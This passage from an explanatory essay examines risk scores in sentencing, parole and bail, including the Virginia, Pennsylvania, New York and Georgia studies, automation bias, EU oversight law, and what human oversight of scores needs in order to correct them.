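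But we can't tell from sentencing records what a judge believed. She may think a young thief will soon grow out of crime. That may well be true over twenty years, but over the three years the score covers, he is still a worse risk than an older man. Or she may think prison would make him more dangerous. Stevenson and Doleac looked for that effect and didn't find it. People just above the cutoff were more likely to be locked up, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely after seven. The estimates for people under 23 were in the same direction but too imprecise to rely on.

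One way to tell a judge's values from her mistakes about risk would be to ask her for a forecast before she chooses a sentence. Suppose the true risks are 25 percent for the 20-year-old and 15 percent for the 40-year-old. A judge who gives those figures and jails only the older man is making a choice about values, but one who puts both men at 15 percent has underestimated the younger man's risk, whatever her values are.

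Even if leniency toward young defendants is a matter of values, it doesn't follow that each judge should decide how to apply it. Virginia's commission could have left age out of the score, as the federal commission did with the Criminal History Category, or set a more generous cutoff for people under 23. Either change would have given every young defendant the same allowance. Virginia relied on judges' discretion instead. That discretion also led to longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same scores, which people who defend it as a way to show mercy have to account for as well.

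Values can also limit how a score is used. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes Norval Morris's theory that punishment should never exceed what the crime deserves and that risk may count only within that limit. Virginia's nonviolent tool fits this theory because it only recommends lighter sentences. The sex offence tool is harder to reconcile with it, because a top score raises a guideline maximum of ten years to forty. The state would have to argue that forty years is no more than the crime deserves.

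Stevenson and Doleac also argue that if judges dislike jailing young people in general, bail studies that count every departure from a risk ranking as a failed prediction will make judges look worse at predicting than they are. This objection is weaker where the law tells judges to consider only misconduct before trial, as it did in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, though judges there may still be reluctant to jail teenagers.

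### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

In 2008, after two men on parole had shot and killed police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the state's parole system. The parole board later received forecasts from its random forest, a type of machine-learning system. Berk (2016) evaluated the effect of these forecasts in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*.

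For each prisoner, the algorithm predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or no arrest. The available predictors included age at first arrest, prior arrests and convictions, the LSI-R score, an intelligence score, misconduct reports and performance at prison work, so the board had more than static factors to work with. Each forecast also had a reliability rating of low, medium or high, which measured how consistently the algorithm reached the same answer for that prisoner, not how often such answers were right.

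A delay in the data created something close to an experiment. Between July and December 2012, some forecasts reached the board before the hearing and others arrived too late to use. The timing seemed to have little to do with the prisoner, and prisoners with and without timely forecasts were similar in most respects other than their current offence. Staff had given priority to people imprisoned for violence, who made up 54 percent of the group with forecasts and 34 percent of the group without.

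Berk concentrated on 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing. The board released 62 percent of those without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. He regards this difference as too small to matter much, and part of it probably reflects the larger share of violent offenders in the forecast group. The board paroled people imprisoned for violence about 10 percentage points less often than others. If their share was also 20 points higher in the forecast group at first hearings, that alone would lower the group's release rate by about 2 points.

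The forecasts had a clearer effect on who went home. These are the release rates for prisoners with highly reliable forecasts:

| Forecast | Nonviolent offence, board did not see forecast | Nonviolent offence, board saw it | Violent offence, board did not see forecast | Violent offence, board saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Arrest for nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
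| Arrest for violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was much more willing to release people whom the algorithm expected to avoid another arrest. This agreement is more encouraging than the record of the Pennsylvania interviewers of the 1970s. But among people imprisoned for nonviolent offences, the board had not distinguished between those the algorithm expected to be arrested for a violent crime and those it expected to be arrested for a nonviolent one. Once the board saw the forecasts, its release rate for the first group fell by 15 percentage points.

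The board seems to have relied too heavily on the current offence. The researchers who built the forecasts had found that it added little once the algorithm had the other facts, but the board hadn't fully accepted this. A man in prison for theft may have a violent past, and a forecast can alert the board to it. For people already in prison for violence, highly reliable forecasts barely changed anything, but medium-reliability forecasts of a violent arrest came with a drop from 61 to 43 percent.

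Berk concludes that, on the balance of evidence, the forecasts reduced rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crime. He reached this conclusion using a method related to the cutoff comparison in Virginia. The result is more favourable than Virginia's, but the board was still learning to use the forecasts and might behave differently once they became routine.

Of the people released after a first hearing, 58 percent had a new arrest within two years. In the same work, Berk projects that the figure would have been about 27 percent if the board had released only people with a forecast of no arrest. No board has tried this. It would also mean refusing parole to everyone with a forecast of a nonviolent arrest, about half of whom the board released.

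The board continued to overrule the algorithm after seeing its forecasts. It paroled about 40 percent of prisoners who were reliably forecast to commit a violent crime, and refused parole to 27 percent of the nonviolent offenders who were reliably forecast to have no arrests. The board may have known something useful about these people. An overall fall in rearrests can't show whether it did, because the forecasts could have improved some decisions while the overrides made others worse.

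### New York's board against a model

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, compared the decisions of New York's parole board with a machine-learning model. They used data on people released on parole from 2012 to 2015 to predict any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years. They then estimated what would have happened if the board had chosen whom to release by predicted risk.

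Laqueur and Copus estimate, in what they call a conservative estimate, that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall arrest rate or the rate of arrests for violent felonies. It could also have removed racial disparities in release at the same time. These results are simulated and fully subject to the selective labels problem, because the additional people who would have been released stayed in prison, and nobody could observe whether they would have been arrested.

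When a board releases more prisoners, the number of arrests can rise even if the arrest rate stays constant. Suppose a board hears 1,000 cases and releases 250 prisoners, of whom 30 percent, or 75 people, are later arrested. If it releases 500 and the rate stays at 30 percent, 150 people will be arrested. Arrests double, but another 175 people go home and are not arrested. The second policy may well be better, but a constant arrest rate doesn't rule out additional crime.

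Laqueur and Copus describe their subject as the cost of decisions that are not based on risk. This is a fair description of what they estimated, but it doesn't prove that the board predicts badly, since boards also deny parole because of how serious the crime was. In those cases the dispute is whether a parole board should punish someone again for a crime that a judge has already punished.

### Georgia and the incentive to change

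A score computed from old facts can also remove a reason for prisoners to change. Kuziemko (2013), in *How should inmates be released from prison?*, gives two possible advantages of parole over fixed sentences. A parole board can give scarce prison space to the riskiest people, if it can judge their risk and time in prison reduces it. Parole can also encourage rehabilitation, because prisoners know they must lower their risk to get out early.

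The incentive is easy to write down. Let p₁ be a prisoner's chance of parole if he completes a course, p₀ his chance if he doesn't, V the value he puts on early release and c the effort the course takes. Leaving aside any other benefit, he has a reason to take it if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c.

A fixed sentence makes p₁ and p₀ equal, so the left side is zero. A binding score based only on a person's past has the same effect. Calvin Alexander's "moderate" rating in Louisiana was such a score, because no amount of study could get him a parole hearing.

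Kuziemko tested this using records on people held in Georgia's state prisons over several decades. The state abruptly changed its release policies several times in those years, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters. An abrupt change can serve as a natural experiment, because prisoners on either side of it should be similar apart from the rules they face. Simply comparing prisoners who earn parole with those who don't would not test this, because the two groups may differ in motivation from the start.

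*Going Off Parole* (2007), an earlier version of Kuziemko's study, reports that when boards had less discretion, prisoners put less effort into rehabilitation and reoffended more after release. Doleac writes in an opinion piece for GCN (2024), a news outlet for government officials, that prisoners in Georgia also committed more disciplinary offences and completed fewer programmes. Kuziemko roughly estimates that the benefits of parole, including the board's ability to ration prison space by risk, outweigh the crimes people commit because they are released sooner.

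Doleac describes a separate study of truth-in-sentencing laws, which restrict early release, as Virginia's did. Prisoners sentenced under the new rules were 4.8 percentage points more likely to return to prison within three years than those sentenced just before. This was a 23 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 21 percent to about 26 percent. She cites the study as further evidence that the chance of parole improves people's later behavior.

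These results are stronger evidence against a binding score like Louisiana's than anything in the Virginia or Pennsylvania studies. They concern how prisoners respond to a rule. Removing the chance of parole for thousands of people may increase the risk the state is trying to avoid, even if the score's forecasts are excellent.

Georgia's experience supports using a parole board over a fixed release date, but it is weaker evidence for human judgment in particular. It can't show that a board would do better than a well-designed score with the same prison records. The prisoner needs a decision that responds to his conduct, and a rule can provide one. PATTERN, the federal tool, automatically takes points off for completed courses.

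### Testing the overrides themselves

A parole board's overrides also depend on who sits on it. Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova found that boards with a higher proportion of Black members departed from their guidelines more often and were more lenient to Black prisoners, who then got parole earlier. This could be favouritism, or it could be a correction if the guidelines overstate Black prisoners' risk, as PATTERN's general scales do. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the people released early reoffended more or less often than others with the same guideline score.

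No parole study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether boards are usually right when they override a risk score. The older studies by Berk, Laqueur and Copus, and Kuziemko provide only indirect evidence.

Decisions after release are easier to test. Parole officers often use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise someone, and can set a higher or lower level than the score indicates. If an agency assigns people to officers at random, researchers can compare the officers' results, as they did with bail judges.

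Suppose two officers each supervise 1,000 people with similar scores. One overrides the score to raise the supervision level for 100 people, and the other does so for 300. If 300 people reoffend in the first caseload and 280 in the second, the 200 extra overrides prevented about 20 people from reoffending, or one for every ten overrides. If the totals are equal, the agency has no evidence that the extra supervision reduced reoffending. Real caseloads are much smaller, so a researcher would have to pool many officers and assume that those who override more often don't differ in other ways that affect reoffending.

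Even this would not test the officer's forecast alone. She might correctly spot someone more dangerous than his score suggests, but watching him more closely might change nothing. Closer supervision also uncovers missed appointments and failed drug tests that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the agency counts those as failures, a good override can look like a bad one, so new convictions would be a safer measure than returns to prison for breaking parole conditions.

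## What human oversight needs in order to work

Suppose two parole examiners each sign an order keeping Martin Hale in the "fair" band. The first has read his hospital report and decided that a man on oxygen could still commit fraud. The second has 40 orders to sign before lunch and has not opened Hale's file. Both orders have a human signature, but only the first examiner was in a position to correct the score.

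The test is whether a different file could have changed each examiner's decision. If Hale's paralysis had been in the report, the first examiner might have decided differently, while the second would have signed anyway. Nobody can detect this difference by counting signatures. Counting overrides is not much better, since an examiner who never departs from the score may have read every file and found no good reason to depart from it.

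### What the law asks for

The supreme courts of Indiana (*Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, 2010) and Wisconsin (*State v. Loomis*, 2016) have approved risk scores at sentencing because judges remain free to disregard them. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS to inform parts of a sentence but not to determine it, and required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

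Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any. The Wisconsin court could answer that it was explaining why one sentence should stand, not saying that scores must never make a difference. But the court's warnings leave judges with little idea of how much weight to give the score.

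In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that the federal prison service had not shown that its psychological and actuarial tools, including Static-99, were valid for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his constitutional claims but held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. That duty falls on the service rather than on individual officials, so the service cannot meet it by telling staff to use their judgment.

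In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A separate directive sets similar limits for criminal law enforcement agencies. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an article on human involvement in AI systems, interprets Article 22 as a test of whether a human took part in the decision, which a rubber stamp might satisfy. Regulators have tried to close that gap. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for example, says a decision can still fall under Article 22 after a human has rubber-stamped it.

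*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. Annex III lists the administration of justice as a high-risk area. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

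The Act applies to AI systems, so it may not cover a simple points table like the Salient Factor Score. A law can require a prison service to employ someone with the power to override a score, but it cannot ensure that the overrides will be right.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, they all rely, without evidence, on people being able to do the oversight they are assigned.

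He thinks they mostly cannot. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one, and the studies he reviews suggest that people do it badly, rejecting accurate advice and accepting inaccurate advice. Explanations often lead them to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

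Green's second objection is that oversight rules help poor tools gain acceptance. When critics say that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a human makes the final decision. If the tool causes harm, the agency can blame that human. In Detroit, for example, police arrested an innocent man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

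Green wants to keep humans involved in decisions that use algorithms. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that the people who will oversee it can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as parole, his default is a human decision, with an algorithm involved only if research shows that it helps.

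The evidence for his first objection is broad, but what it shows depends on the comparison. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that tested people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. This test is demanding because officials who improve a lot with a score still fail it if the score alone does better. Someone who thinks it unfair to let a score decide parole has already ruled out using the score alone, so the useful comparison for her is between officials who see the score and officials who don't.

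In many experiments, volunteers read only a short profile on a screen, so their bad decisions to override the risk score are weak evidence of how well an examiner with a hospital report would judge when to override it.

If a score omits something essential, Green would add it or, if that is not feasible, stop using the score. Adding a factor as rare as a paralysing stroke is impractical, and dropping the score would leave the board with unaided judgment, which also has a poor record. Green also proposes testing the score and the officials together, which seems better than dropping the score for every prisoner because it is unreliable for a few.

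These replies do not answer his second objection. If a tool should not influence parole at all, using it is wrong even if officials correct every error in its scores. An agency could also cite those corrections as a reason to keep the tool.

### Automation bias in the laboratory and in court

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. An examiner would show it if she accepted Hale's score of 4 despite having court papers in front of her that proved one of the convictions belonged to someone else, or if she missed a threat in his letters because the system had not flagged it. Agreeing with a score does not prove automation bias, since the score may be right.

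Some officials defer too much to automated systems. Green cites a study in which London police treated live face-recognition matches as correct three times as often as they were.

Judges have behaved differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. In Virginia, they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency, and in Dane County, seeing the score raised their agreement with it by only about five percentage points. So judges don't seem to defer blindly to scores in general, but these figures cannot show whether they defer in the few cases where the file plainly contradicts the score.

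Scores can also change what officials think about. In several experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and laypeople making simulated bail or sentencing decisions gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, if they saw a risk score. An examiner who sees the word "poor" may spend less time on whether the prisoner has already served enough for his crime, and checking her forecasts against later arrests would not reveal this.

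*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts follow whatever score they see, using admissions at a selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted who would get in. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

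When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. But the data are also compatible with an increase of about one point. Because only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, which applicants would care about.

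The officers also had material that the models lacked, such as recommendation letters, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. Parole examiners with full files and an advisory score might likewise not be swayed by arbitrary differences in scores. But that would not show that their judgment was good, because an officer who ignored every score would produce the same result. The study did not try to measure whether the decisions were correct.

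A laboratory study of parole decisions suggests the opposite. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came partly from COMPAS data. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. The order of the three conditions varied.

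The recommendations were fake and, by design, right half the time. Someone who ignored them would have agreed with them in about 50 percent of cases. Participants agreed in 59 percent, the rate expected if they had blindly followed the advice in about 18 of every 100 decisions and ignored it in the rest. With the chart, agreement was 57 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was about 60 percent in every condition.

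Daish and colleagues' main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates. The average gap was 27 points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts. But chance produces smaller gaps when people make more decisions. If a participant is 60 percent accurate for both groups, chance alone produces an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Most of the apparent improvement could have come from differences in the number of decisions. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged this effect too small to be significant, but repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would be more convincing.

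As a precaution that takes little effort, agencies can have officials record a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green lists this among the more promising ideas, since some experiments have found that it improves how people use algorithmic advice. It also gives the agency a record of what its officials believed without the score.

### Five conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept much of the criticism of oversight and ask what it needs in order to succeed. They argue that the person overseeing a system needs the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. They also argue that the first three are enough to make her morally responsible for what she does. This helps with Green's worry about blame, because an agency that gives an official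 no real power or information cannot fairly treat a bad outcome as her fault.

To correct for a score's narrow inputs, a parole examiner has to learn a relevant fact that the score leaves out, have time to consider it and have permission to act on it. She also has to be willing to act, even if a mistake would look bad. To give that fact the right weight, she needs to know how her earlier judgments turned out.

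Studies of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence on how access to facts outside the score affects oversight. A tool there estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff consult it when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions depended on the case as well as the score, so they were doing more than signing off on the tool's estimate.

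In another study, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. With staff judgment, the gap was 9 percent. The smaller gap does not show that the additional decisions were right, because it can come from missing children in danger as well as from sparing families a needless investigation. Neither study proves that private information made the difference, since staff may have noticed that a score looked odd given the records they could see.

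Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University in which, by one estimate, advisers plausibly relied on facts outside the algorithm for about two-thirds of their interventions. But they also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Access to more facts makes it possible for people to correct an algorithm, but does not make them likely to do so in every setting.

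Authority to depart from the score is the easiest condition to check. Louisiana's board lacks it for prisoners whose rating is too high. Elsewhere it often exists on paper but may be difficult to use. Virginia's paperwork rules, for example, made harsh overrides easier than lenient ones. Authority alone is also not enough. Lee and colleagues report that Kentucky judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

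There is little evidence on whether more time improves oversight. Most bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city took less than five minutes, but nobody has shown that the same judges would have made better overrides in 20 minutes. There is still a strong practical reason to provide time, since a fact in a medical report cannot help a prisoner if nobody reads it. Sterz and colleagues add that people lose concentration when a job is uneventful. If two prisoners in 100 have a decisive fact outside the score, an examiner will read about 50 files for each such fact she finds, and she has to read them all with equal care.

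### Blame and feedback

Kentucky's bail reform shows how blame can affect decisions. Before June 2011, judges there could already see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. The reform recommended against money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The risk calculation did not change, so if judges used scores only to improve their forecasts, the recommendation should have made no difference.

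*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 percent compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. The recommendation caused only part of this rise, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had used in about 80 percent of cases before the reform. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

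Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without a score that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Her explanation is that judges bear less of the blame when they follow a recommendation. Suppose a judge assigns a penalty of 1 to every bail order and a penalty of 10 to the blame for releasing someone who reoffends. The judge will set bail for anyone with a risk above 10 percent. If a lenient recommendation removes half the blame, the threshold rises to 20 percent, even though the judge's forecasts are the same. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or simply taken the suggested option because it was there.

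If Albright is right, advice protects officials only when they follow it. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain bears all the blame if the release goes wrong, and the recommendation can be used against her. An advisory score can then become nearly binding when it favours detention. An agency could reduce this pressure by judging officials on groups of decisions. If an examiner releases 20 people and gives each a 10 percent chance of reoffending, she expects two of them to reoffend, and her superiors should not treat either case as a scandal. She should still face some consequences for her decisions, because otherwise she would have less reason to read the file.

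Officials need feedback because one who never learns how her cases turned out cannot know whether the facts she relies on are useful. In the recidivism experiments, algorithms outperformed people by a wider margin when the people got no feedback. Parole examiners seldom get feedback promptly.

Partial feedback may be worse than none. If examiners hear only about prisoners who commit terrible crimes after release, they learn nothing from the hundreds who did well, and they can't see how the prisoners they kept in prison would have behaved. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges became harsher after a single released defendant committed such a crime. An agency should therefore send each examiner the results for everyone she recommended for release, along with the forecasts she made at the time.

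### Finding the cases where a human adds something

With recorded forecasts and results, an agency can find out where its examiners' judgment is worth using. The method that Alur and colleagues tested on X-rays could work in five steps:

1. Choose a class of models that predict reoffending from the recorded facts.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of those models can do much to tell who reoffended.
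3. Within each group, compare the examiners' forecasts with what happened.
4. Fit a separate line in each group that predicts the outcome from the examiner's forecast.
5. For a new prisoner, find his group and use its line.

Take two groups of 200 released prisoners, each with a reoffending rate of 40 percent. In both groups, examiners had marked half the people as likely to reoffend:

| | Marked likely to reoffend | Marked unlikely |
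|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 100 reoffended | 30 of 100 reoffended |
| Group B | 40 of 100 reoffended | 40 of 100 reoffended |

For a new prisoner in Group A, the prediction should be 50 percent if the examiner marks him as likely to reoffend and 30 percent if she does not. In Group B, her judgment does not help predict reoffending, so the prediction should stay at 40 percent either way. Using her judgment reduces the average squared error in Group A only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23, but the 20-point difference between the two predictions could decide whether a prisoner is released.

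If the first step uses only models that are simple sums, an examiner may beat them without private information, by combining the recorded facts in a cleverer way. A wider class of models would rule out more of these alternative explanations and make private information more likely. The method can also use an examiner's written notes if another model turns them into a forecast.

Parole examiners' judgment is harder to test than X-ray readings. A board that refuses parole to everyone an examiner marks as dangerous will never find out whether the examiner was right about them. Examiners also need to make their forecasts before they see the score, or their marks may partly copy it. And since some officials judge risk much better than others, pooled results that show no relationship between marks and outcomes could hide one or two examiners whose judgment is excellent.

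The method also cannot deal with a rare, broken-leg fact. If only one man in Group A has had a stroke, the line for the group would treat the examiner's view of him like her view of everyone else. The method works best for judgments that examiners make often, such as whether a prisoner has a realistic plan for release. An agency that used it would still need to let officials override the score when a rare fact appears.

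McLaughlin and Spiess study how to give advice to someone who will follow it only some of the time. In an online experiment, they asked people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would take advice only when they were uncertain. People who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. A parole tool designed this way might make no recommendation in cases where examiners usually decide well.

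Sterz and colleagues describe another division of labour, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human. That would give the human more time for the doubtful cases. But the machine's confidence is based only on the score's inputs, and it could be equally high for Hale whether or not he needed oxygen. Someone still has to check the high-confidence cases for decisive facts that the inputs leave out.

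### Reasons, audits, rescoring and the right to contest

Other measures correct different errors:

| Measure | What it can correct | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Alur and colleagues | The wrong weight on judgments that examiners make often | Rare facts |
| Written reasons for overrides | Departures based on no checkable fact | Cases where an official wrongly follows the score |
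| Audits by decision-maker | Officials who do consistently badly | Mistakes by officials with few cases |
| Rescoring after set events | Inputs that are out of date | Facts outside the feature set |
| A right to contest | Errors and omissions that the prisoner knows about | Errors he cannot see or prove |

Written reasons take little effort, but their effect depends on who has to write them. If only officials who depart from the score must explain themselves, some will follow it to avoid the paperwork. Requiring a short reason either way would remove that incentive. The reasons would be more useful if officials had to say whether they relied on a document, an impression from the hearing, or an aim other than reducing risk. The agency could then check whether overrides based on documents turn out better than those based on impressions, excluding decisions made for other aims because they weren't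 predictions of risk.

Audits can compare officials' results and check whether they override scores more often against one racial group, as Green recommends. Some European guidance treats a human who almost always agrees with an algorithm as a warning sign. Such agreement is a good reason to review an examiner's files, but setting a target for the number of overrides would be a mistake. An examiner who has to depart from the score in 10 percent of cases will invent exceptions if only 2 percent are real.

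An agency can rescore a prisoner whenever he finishes a course, moves into a new age band or wins an appeal against an old conviction, rather than wait for a scheduled review. Hale's illness would not change his score, so his diagnosis should trigger a human review instead, with the hospital report attached.

The prisoner is often the first to know that a record is wrong or is missing something important. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 men by post who had been through parole in California after a median of 17 years in prison. The survey covered preparing for parole hearings and did not ask specifically about challenging a risk score, but the answers suggest what a right to challenge one would require.

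Several men said hearings depended too much on impressions. Commissioners could think they were being manipulative if they spoke well, or that they had not changed if they spoke badly. They wanted a tool that would collect their certificates and other evidence of progress and match it to what the board looks for. One man said if such a tool showed strong evidence of change, a board that refused him would have to "clearly articulate why".

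The participants were asking for more records and more use of software, though they might be expected to distrust both. Their request makes sense if the alternative is a commissioner's impression. But a tool that counts certificates would also be narrow, and would favour men in prisons that offer many courses. All the participants had been released, and the researchers found them mainly through organisations that help people after prison. Men whom the board kept refusing might have asked for something else.

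The answers also show that a right to contest could benefit some people more than others. Many of the men had relied on relatives to find housing, gather documents and write to organisations, and some of those relatives could not read English well. One participant said that people without outside help were at a complete disadvantage. Green similarly worries that when laws let people request human review only after an automated decision, many will not know how to ask, and corrections can come too late.

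A prisoner's right to contest his score would work only if the agency gave him the inputs and their weights before the decision, helped him collect evidence, and had someone with the power to change the result answer him in writing. Hale could use his federal worksheet to find a conviction that wasn't his. Calvin Alexander, who cannot read or write, would need someone to go through his TIGER rating with him, and Louisiana would first have to disclose how it calculated the rating.
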